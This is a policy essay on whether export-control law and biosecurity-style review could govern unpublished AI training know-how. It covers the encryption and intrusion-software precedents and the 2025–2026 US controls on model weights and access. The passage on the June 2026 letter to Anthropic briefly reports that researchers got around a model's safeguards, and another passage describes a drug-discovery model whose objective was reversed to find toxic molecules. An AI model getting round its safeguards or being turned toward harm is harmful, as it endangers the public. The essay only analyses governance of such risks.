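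The secure facilities are trusted research environments, which health researchers already use for patient records. Approved users run their code where the data is held, and only checked results can leave. For the most hazardous data, users could not take out the weights of a model trained there. A facility with enough computing power for AI is expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues wanted Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories could use.

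An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to everyone, including private laboratories. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification within a guaranteed time. The Board or its delegates would handle the most worrying experiments. Researchers could appeal to a neutral body, and policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

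Bloomfield and colleagues criticised the DURC policies for giving scientists the vague standard of what one can "reasonably anticipate". But their own definitions begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable" a model to learn something. They regard the levels as a first draft and expect the Board to replace such phrases with named virus families, types of data and quantities.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Its stated aim is to control the most worrying data before they become generally available to AI developers. A rule also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Excluding existing data has a drawback, because existing sequences were enough to restore some of Evo 2's missing ability. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental measurements of a mutation's effects are more dangerous than sequences alone, but they acknowledge that several models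 already predict viral fitness from sequences. If models can learn enough from sequences alone, the levels would need revising, and much of the dangerous material would already be public.

Even so, the proposal avoids weaknesses in the tests for training details. A data set is an identifiable object with an owner, like a file of weights, and its link to a dangerous ability is fairly specific. Producing it takes laboratory skill and money, and the review happens before it exists. The proposal also sensibly makes the rules public while protecting the data, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. A learning rate has none of these features. Filtering rules for a language model have some of them, but the texts they exclude are often already on the web, so there may be nothing left to protect.

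### Private money

The main sanction in the life-sciences policies is the loss of federal grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded that this sanction is unavailable for large language models, since their developers rely mostly on private money. They added that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another, and that some development could happen in secret. The U.S. Government policy's warning to institutions without federal funding covers contracts as well as grants. An interagency group is also to explore further rules for privately funded work. A similar warning about contracts might influence an AI developer that sells to federal agencies, but not one whose customers are elsewhere.

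Bloomfield and colleagues observed that grant conditions have left much of the private sector with only voluntary commitments, so they looked to Congress for legislation. If Congress is slow, they would have the National Institutes of Health (NIH) act first, as it did with rules for research on human subjects. That fallback makes sense in biology, where NIH funds much of the work, but in AI, interim rules attached to grants would bind universities and miss the largest developers.

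The European Union regulates developers it doesn't fund. Chan and colleagues describe its duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which include evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting, with a partial exemption for openly released models. These duties concern a model's risks and don't determine which training details the provider may publish. A law based on the outcome version of the test would carry real penalties, but they would apply to nearly every technical paper in the field.

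### Methods with many outcomes

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also conceded that generative models have no specific purpose, which makes their benefits hard to assess. The harms are hard to assess for the same reason, and an example from chemistry shows that a small change may be enough to make a useful model harmful. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the objective of a generative model for drug discovery, so that it looked for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours, the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new.

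The useful and dangerous versions shared almost everything that a technical report would describe, so a test applied to the architecture or the training settings would have to classify both the same way. The important difference was the reversed objective, which can be stated in one sentence and which a chemist could think of unaided.

Chan and colleagues address this kind of problem by assigning risk levels to capabilities in context. They rate protein design as a moderate risk in isolation and a higher one when the user can also order DNA or run an automated laboratory. They then look for the point where a safeguard would work best, which is often a later step. DNA synthesis is a good candidate because a digital design must become a physical molecule at that step. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter calling for mandatory screening of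 synthetic DNA orders, Nextgov reported.

This is probably the best answer for optimiser settings and other general methods, since it lets developers publish them and puts the control closer to the harm. It has two weaknesses. First, Chan and colleagues describe their levels as a rough guide for governance, not a validated score, so reviewers could disagree about them. Second, some misuse has no physical bottleneck. Someone who trains a model to write fraudulent messages needs no laboratory supplies, and once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

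### Researchers as judges of their own work

A machine learning version of the 2026 procedure would presumably start with a statement from the training team, who know most about the method but may want to publish it or launch a product. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a debate in bioethics over whether self-regulation works when scientists take part in good faith, or depends too heavily on their ability to judge security risks. They leave open whether self-regulation could work in AI, partly because companies also need to promote their products.

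Some evidence comes from research on AI agents that attack computer systems, usually to test their security. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined 54 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, that introduced such agents. Of these, 31 (57 per cent) recognised that the work was dual-use, and seven of those 31 reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricted access to the code or specific advice on defending against AI attackers. Across all 54 papers, only eight (15 per cent) reported one, or about a third if generic security advice counts.

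Each of these papers introduced a working attack tool, so dual use should have been easier to recognise than in a training schedule. But the study measures only what researchers wrote. Happe and Cito treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, and a team may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Most of the researchers also had no form to sign and faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that researchers would make false declarations, but fairly good evidence that those who recognise a risk don't reliably describe a remedy.

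Wain-Hobson defends the 2026 policy's decision to place responsibility on investigators because they have the knowledge. That is a good reason to start with them, but not to leave the whole decision to them. Bloomfield and colleagues would let researchers make the first classification, but someone else would check it under rules that leave little room for opinion, and a neutral body would hear appeals. They thought full self-regulation was probably inappropriate for pathogen data.

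Security conferences offer another kind of outside check. Several now reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements, whoever paid for the research, but they can reject only work that someone submits. DeepSeek-AI and OpenAI can publish training details on their own websites, so an outside reviewer would have to see those details before release. Few people outside the leading developers could judge a new reinforcement-learning recipe, and many of those who are qualified to do so work for a competitor.

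## How export-control law sorts technical information

The life-sciences policies mainly reach researchers who take federal money. United States export-control law also applies to private companies, regardless of who funds their work, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Officials consider danger when they write the control list. An engineer with a particular drawing or formula compares it with that list and a set of definitions, and usually doesn't have to predict how someone might misuse it.

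### Five questions about a piece of information

The Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial and dual-use items, while the State Department runs separate rules for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets the regulations' scope. The bureau is the Commerce Department agency that administers them. For technical information, the analysis comes down to five questions:

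1. Is it technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some item?
2. Is that item on the control list?
3. Is the information "required", meaning specifically responsible for the performance that put the item on the list?
4. Has someone published it, or does it come from fundamental research?
5. Who will receive it?

A yes to the question about publication or research normally ends the inquiry, so a lawyer may well start there.

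The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines *technology* to include information in any form, such as blueprints, formulas, conversations and what a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. *Development* covers the stages from design research to the testing of prototypes. *Use* means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

*Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), includes goods, software and technology. The list has ten categories, and each entry has a code. In 1E001, for example, the 1 stands for materials and the E for technology. The regulations also mention an entry for the weights of certain AI models. An item that is subject to the regulations but not on the list usually needs no licence, unless the destination or the user is under special restrictions.

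Much information about a listed item is not controlled because it isn't *required*. The term covers only the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Methods A, B and C can produce a version that reaches 399 megahertz, and adding D and E produces one that reaches 400. Only D and E are required technology, even though the faster product also depends on A, B and C. Under the Bureau's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, D and E remain controlled even when a manufacturer uses them in a slower product.

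Information counts as *published* under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Information available in open libraries, at open conferences or on public websites qualifies. So does a manuscript submitted to a journal's editors, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

*Fundamental research* is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Its results fall outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. A sponsor can check a paper for patentable inventions or for the sponsor's confidential information without ending the exclusion. A company can do fundamental research, but if it later decides to keep a result to itself, that result comes under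 the regulations.

Sharing information that is still controlled at this point may require a licence, depending on who receives it. Letting a foreign person inspect an item can *release* technology, and so can a conversation or an email. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Telling a Chinese citizen something in a California office can therefore require the same licence as emailing it to Beijing. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

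Whether a release needs a licence depends on the country and on why the item is on the list. The eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, for example, includes an exception for universities that release technology to their own full-time regular employees. Sending a file abroad under strong end-to-end encryption isn't an export if the sender meets certain conditions, but knowingly giving a foreign person the password needs the same permission as giving them the contents.

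The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defined release to include applying personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States to situations abroad. The current definition leaves this out. An engineer who explains a controlled process to a new employer overseas still releases it, but officials are unlikely to find out.

### A carbon-fibre recipe

Aircraft and car makers build parts from prepreg, which is carbon fibre already soaked in resin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for Preparing Commodity Classification ("CCATS") Requests* (2011) explains how the rules apply to prepreg, using the thresholds then in force. Suppose an American company has developed a new prepreg and wants to send the manufacturing recipe to a supplier abroad.

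The recipe is clearly production technology. Whether the prepreg is on the list depends on measurements. At the time, the fibre's specific modulus (its stiffness divided by its weight per unit of volume) had to exceed 10.15 × 10⁶ metres, and its specific tensile strength had to exceed 17.7 × 10⁴ metres. For an illustrative fibre with a stiffness of 210 gigapascals and a density of 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre, the specific modulus is

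(210 × 10⁹) ÷ (1,800 × 9.81) ≈ 11.9 × 10⁶ metres.

If the fibre's strength is 3.5 gigapascals, the same division gives 19.8 × 10⁴ metres, so it passes both thresholds. The prepreg's classification then depends on its resin. For most resins, the threshold was a glass transition temperature (the point at which the hard resin begins to soften) of at least 232 °C. A prepreg whose resin softens at 240 °C falls under the strict entry, and the required technology for it falls under 1E001, while a prepreg whose resin softens at 200 °C falls under a more lenient entry.

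Assuming the stricter entry, the company still has to identify the required parts of its information.

| Information about the prepreg | Required technology? |
|---|---|
| The complete recipe that gives the material its controlled properties | Yes |
| The chemical formula of the resin | Usually |
| A resin film temperature of 135 °F, also common in lesser materials | No |
| A note that 135 °F is part of the controlled recipe | Yes |
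| Strength-test results by themselves | No |
| The same results together with the processing details | Yes |
| General criteria for choosing a fibre | No |

The company has kept the recipe secret, so it is neither published nor fundamental research. Sending it to the supplier is an export, and whether that export needs a licence depends on the supplier's country. Showing it to a foreign engineer at the company's factory is a deemed export, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

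This procedure distinguishes between details more finely than either version of the life-sciences test. It also helps resolve disagreements, because a company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a formal classification. But the bureau warned that small changes in the facts can change the answer, and that its determinations are only as good as the information in the request. The procedure also depends on a measurable property, such as a softening temperature, for which officials can set a threshold.

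### Publication ends control

The company could also publish the whole recipe on its website. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an owner with full rights to technology controlled under 1E001 may publish it without a licence, including on the internet. The regulations would then no longer cover the recipe, and the company could discuss the published information with any foreign engineer, even if sharing it privately with one foreign supplier would have required a licence.

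This arrangement makes some sense, because a licence rule for public information would mostly burden people in the United States, while foreign readers could get the information without their help. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep valuable recipes secret, and the law then supports a decision they have already made. It offers much less protection when the owner wants to publish. Export licences also can't retrieve information that has already been published or leaked, though a person who posts a stolen recipe may be guilty of other offences.

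A process can remain under export control even after its details have been published separately. If each temperature and pressure is public but nobody has revealed which combination produces the controlled material, the link between that combination and the material remains controlled. Conjecture's secrecy rule similarly treated the company's use of a published technique as sensitive.

Under the current American definition, the exclusion would apply to a manuscript like Fouchier's H5N1 paper, for which the Dutch government required an export licence, as soon as the author sent it to a journal for publication. Papers outside the export rules can still be subject to other legal obligations. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher's Energy Department grant required clearance before publication, and publishing without it could bring penalties under other laws.

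Congress and the bureau can make exceptions, and the current definition of "published" has two. One covers some encryption software. The other covers files posted online that can be loaded directly into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its frame. The firearm exception covers only files that a machine can execute with little further skill from the user, so a written description of how guns work remains free to publish.

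### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States still classed encryption as a munition, so exporting a strong product required a State Department licence. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software more easily if its secret keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

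Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. A district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the judge reached the same conclusion about the new rules.

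In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with the trial judge in *Bernstein* by two votes to one. The majority observed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and objected that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection against delay. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003. The argument in *Bernstein* is therefore influential, but it is not binding appellate precedent.

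Treating printed and electronic copies differently proved awkward. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that the book *Applied Cryptography* needed no licence from the department, but that a disk containing source code from the book did. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, later took its source code abroad as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security still excludes encryption source code in printed books from its controls, but it controls electronic code unless the code meets extra conditions for public release.

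Those conditions have become much easier to meet. New rules in January 2000 allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government of its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) removed reporting requirements for certain encryption items, so most open-source projects no longer have to send a notice unless they use non-standard cryptography. Since 2024, engineers drafting a public standard have also been able to share some controlled encryption technology with one another.

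Officials argued that export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption and helped intelligence agencies read foreign communications. In 1996, a National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had contained exports of American encryption hardware reasonably well, but software and algorithms less well, and recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. Outsiders can't check how much intelligence the delay produced, because the evidence is largely secret.

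The controls restricted products more effectively than knowledge. A large software company needed foreign customers and had a reputation to lose, so it often shipped a weaker version, but a mathematician abroad could read the published algorithms and write a strong program. The weaker versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make some browsers and websites fall back to export-grade encryption from the 1990s, which by then was easy to break.

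### Free-speech limits on controlling publication

In 1978, long before *Bernstein*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using arms-export rules to license private researchers' publications on cryptography was unconstitutional. Officials could still restrict classified information and work under government contracts.

Courts have been more willing to accept limits on private technical help to a foreign customer. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a company faced prosecution for giving a French firm technical data related to missile parts. The appeals court allowed the government to control such help only if the information was significantly and directly related to specific items on the munitions list, and the exporter knew or had reason to know that the recipient would use it for those items. Deemed-export rules also concern transfers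 to particular people.

The government can sometimes block publication. In 1979 a judge used a law on nuclear secrets to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted an extraordinary danger as grounds for the restraint. The government dropped the case later that year, before higher courts could decide whether he was right, because others had independently published similar information and made the restraint useless.

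Courts have not settled how much weight to give to what software does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that a court should consider the code's functional capabilities when weighing the government's interest. This gives officials more room to restrict a file that runs an attack, or prints a gun, than an article explaining the idea. By the same reasoning, requiring a licence to publish ordinary optimiser settings would probably face a serious constitutional challenge, while a restriction on sending a company's secret training code to a named foreign laboratory would be easier to defend.

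### Intrusion software

The second software precedent began when activists and researchers found commercial spyware from European companies on the devices of journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added an entry for tools related to *intrusion software*. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

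The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but they did not put the software itself on the list. The technology control caused most of the trouble. A researcher who discovers a security flaw often proves that it is serious by writing an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of the flaw. Explaining the exploit to the company that can fix the flaw may also reveal how to develop intrusion software.

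Wassenaar decisions take effect through each member's own law. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export these items to every country except Canada. The proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws across borders. Researchers feared that a deemed-export rule would apply even to a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office.

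Publishing an exploit would have taken it outside the regulations, but this was the wrong remedy while the software's maker was still repairing the flaw. During that time, the information is neither public nor fully secret, so the exclusion for published information doesn't apply. A researcher could have released an exploit to everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might have needed one to send it privately to a foreign company for repair. A control on training details could create the same incentive to publish if it made confidential reporting to a foreign evaluator harder than open publication.

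The department did not adopt its proposal, and the United States asked other members to change the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for two purposes, which American regulations now define. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, *vulnerability disclosure* means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, in order to resolve it. *Cyber incident response* means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Sharing a technique with a repair team can therefore be exempt even if selling the same technique for spying requires a licence.

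The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. A new licence exception allows most cybersecurity exports without a licence. It excludes the most heavily sanctioned countries and many transfers to governments that raise security concerns, and it doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission. Officials said the rule was meant to restrict tools for surveillance and malicious hacking while leaving ordinary security work alone.

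The long revision shows how much harm an imprecise technology control can do in a field where attackers and defenders share methods. It also shows that regulators can repair such a control by looking at purpose and recipient instead of trying to separate good techniques from bad ones. That repair suited vulnerability research because the software's maker was an obvious recipient who could fix the flaw. A general method for training better models has no equivalent recipient, because nobody can fix everything that other people might do with it.

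Human-rights groups had supported controls on spyware so that governments could stop sales to abusive police and intelligence agencies, and the controls have had some results. In 2016 Italy revoked a broad export licence held by Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the necessary licence. But Italy had granted Hacking Team the licence in the first place, and the FinFisher charges concerned a sale that the control had failed to prevent. Both companies also sold finished products under contracts, so investigators had a seller, a customer and records to examine, which is far more evidence than engineers leave when they explain a hacking technique to one another.

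## Export controls on AI models and the place of training know-how

The United States first added AI model weights to its export control list in January 2025, under entry 4E091. The government never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, officials used export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of its models. Neither measure named a training detail, but together they show how much of a training run export rules can reach.

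### The January 2025 entry for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the entry in the last week of the Biden administration, alongside worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. It applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Officials would have refused licences by default, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The licence requirement covered every destination because the bureau thought that even a copy held by a trustworthy company in an allied country added to the risk of theft.

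The Bureau of Industry and Security also said it singled out the weights because developers often document their basic architectures and supporting code in public. Outsiders can reverse-engineer much of the rest, it said, and doing so may be far easier than training new weights. That reasoning applies better to a network's architecture than to a reinforcement-learning recipe, which an outsider can't easily reconstruct from a finished model.

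The entry excluded open-weight models, in line with the general rule that published information is not subject to export controls. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download a better one for free.

The second exclusion made the boundary move. Suppose officials rate models on a single index of ability, and three American companies each have a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The models score 60, 70 and 80.

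| Score of the best open-weight model | Closed model scoring 60 | Closed model scoring 70 | Closed model scoring 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| 65 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| 75 | Free | Free | Controlled |

Officials might refuse a licence in March for the American model that scores 70. If a laboratory in another country then released an open model that scores 75, the developer might no longer need a licence in April, even though its model had not changed. The boundary could only rise, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

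How fast it rose would depend on how officials measured power. If they compared training compute, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would release no closed models from control, since it was trained with roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. If they compared test scores, an efficiently trained open model could release closed models trained with ten times as much compute. A published training method could then loosen the control on other companies' weights by helping an open-weight developer build a better model.

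### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind the framework. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the head of the bureau told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

For 18 months, companies had to decide for themselves how to treat a rule that was still law but that nobody enforced. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the announcement was itself a rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026, then withdrew it in March.

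The rule that finally removed the entry took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a companion rule on certain foreign-made weights was also removed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced", so no licensing record shows how officials would have applied the moving boundary.

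### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the result as a global kill switch.

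Officials acted after a company told them that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government's side said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The government never made its evidence public.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence for any item it regulates if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach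 military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers objected to how the letter treated the word "technology". In export law, technology always relates to some other item, and the letter didn't identify any item that needed Fable or Mythos. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

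The word "release" caused even more difficulty. Fable's users send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model stretches the term considerably, because the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that technology isn't revealed just because someone could potentially access it. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

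The department's best reply is probably that enough access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, even though the weights stay where they are. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a release.

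Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought its authority was at least plausible. He treated the weights, the outputs and access to the running model as separate questions. Weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. An output might count as technology if it helped someone develop a listed hacking tool. A ban on all access was the hardest to justify, because it depended on showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous outputs.

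Another problem was that the military-intelligence regulation is about specific states, whereas the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadian programmers who worked for Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. In its complaint, Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that the models were informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects.

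On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Legion then dropped its case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No court has therefore ruled on the department's reading of the law, and the department could send a similar letter to another developer.

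Entry 4E091 formally remained on the control list throughout the dispute, although both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review treat it as already rescinded. It would have been little help to the department, because it covered model weights and the dispute was about access.

The letter also shows how little the law addresses training details, because the licence requirement named only the two models. While it was in force, Anthropic couldn't let a Canadian employee type a question into Fable 5, but the letter's wording didn't prevent a colleague from telling that employee which learning-rate schedule was used to train the model.

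### Where the eight details stand

The control list covers technology only if it is required for a listed item. Since November 2026 the list has had no entry for model weights, the most obvious item that training know-how could be required for. Holland & Knight, writing on 1 December, lists no replacement among the rule's significant changes. The starting assumption is therefore that none of the eight details is on the list, however valuable.

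They are probably still subject to the regulations. The bureau described AI models as software programs in its 2025 framework, and unpublished information about developing software counts as technology. Because this information is unlisted, exporting it would usually need no licence. The verdicts below are inferences from the rules, since the bureau doesn't appear to have published a decision on any of the eight.

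#### Know-how about chips

The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a United States arms embargo. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts that threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers "associated software and technology", so it could conceivably bring some training know-how back under export controls.

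Stability know-how is the only real candidate, because it concerns large numbers of these chips. Most of it would still fail the test of being "required". A chip's design and manufacture give it the controlled level of performance, and a rule for restarting a run from a checkpoint contributes nothing to that. Such a rule helps someone operate the chips, but operation is only one of six activities in the legal definition of "use", and lawyers usually read the definition as requiring all six. Passages that include a chipmaker's confidential design information, or notes from a developer that designs its own chips, could need a licence even though the rest of the document doesn't.

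#### Know-how about hacking tools

A reinforcement-learning recipe that trains a model specifically to write working exploits might count as required technology under the export-control entry for intrusion-software tools, which is easy to overlook. A recipe for general coding skill would not, even if the resulting model were good at hacking, because the model would have been designed for something else. Even if the entry applied, the licence exception for cybersecurity would cover many transfers.

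#### Military intelligence

The regulation on military-intelligence users applies to any item subject to the export rules, whether or not it is on the control list. An American company would need a licence to send its filtering rules or failed-run logs if it knew that a Chinese military-intelligence unit would use them. The bureau could also tell a company by letter that sharing a particular training recipe carries that risk, much as it did with Anthropic's models.

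This route can cover all eight details, at least where they are unpublished technical information, so it doesn't help sort them. It distinguishes between recipients, and therefore treats a learning rate and a recipe for training a hacking model the same way if they are going to the same place.

The resulting law restricts chips more tightly than training know-how. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule's preamble extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is training models for a Chinese company. A chip supplier therefore has to ask who will benefit from a training run on another continent. But an American engineer could probably email an unpublished training recipe to the same Chinese company without a licence, if the company had no military-intelligence connection and was not on a list of restricted parties.

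### What entry 4E091 would have changed

If the government had kept and enforced 4E091, many closed laboratories would have needed a licence to export their model weights, but probably not their training details, because the entry listed the weights themselves. Controlling the training details would have required additional wording or a broad reading of the rules on technology for listed items.

An entry with the further wording is the most obvious way to bring training know-how under control. The threshold in 4E091 was 10²⁶ operations, so the required know-how would be whatever lets a developer complete a run of that size, just as the required know-how in the bureau's example is the two methods that bring the product up to 400 megahertz.

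Stability know-how would qualify almost by definition. Some optimiser settings might also qualify, if they are needed only for extremely large batches. But a method that produced an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations wouldn't be required for anything on the list, because weights trained that way would fall below the threshold. The control would therefore cover knowledge about how to use more compute but not knowledge about how to need less, which may well be more useful to a rival that is short of chips.

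| Unpublished training detail | Control list since November 2026 | If 4E091 had also covered required know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Not listed | Not caught, though it decides whether the weights are controlled |
| Architecture and parameter count | Not listed | Mostly not caught, since the same layouts work in smaller runs |
| Optimiser settings and schedule | Not listed | Caught only if specific to very large runs |
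| Rules for filtering hazardous material | Not listed | Not caught |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Not listed, unless it serves a specially designed hacking tool | Caught only if it lets a run absorb far more compute |
| Stability know-how | Not listed, apart from any chip-design information | Caught |
| Records of failed runs | Not listed | Caught where they show how to complete a very large run |
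| Bare fact that a method works at scale | Not listed | Probably not caught, since it contains no method |
| *For comparison: the weights* | Not listed | Controlled if closed, above 10²⁶ operations and not overtaken by an open model |

The right-hand column nearly reverses the results of the life-sciences test. Filtering rules, which both versions of that test caught, would be uncontrolled. Stability know-how, which the list version let through and few misusers could apply, would be the main target. The results differ because a compute threshold, though easy to verify, does not indicate which knowledge would help someone do harm.

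The moving boundary would also have applied to know-how. Once an open-weight model overtook a closed one, the closed model's weights would no longer have been controlled, and the know-how behind it would have stayed controlled only if it was also required for some stronger model. A model release in another country could therefore have changed whether an engineer's notes were controlled.

### The argument for controlling algorithmic secrets

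MIRI made its own research secret by default in 2018, and its 2025 research agenda on AI governance proposed something similar for other organisations. The agenda called for securing algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and raised the possibility of restricting their publication. Asking companies to guard what they already want to keep secret is quite different from stopping people from publishing what they want to share.

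The case for acting starts from the chip controls. They limit what a rival can do with a given method, so a better method weakens them. A rough calculation shows by how much. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. In a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the 750 chips allowed without a licence could perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

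That is almost exactly the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If someone shared a training method that needed a quarter of the compute, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three months. A government that counts chips this precisely but lets people email such a method abroad appears to have an inconsistent policy.

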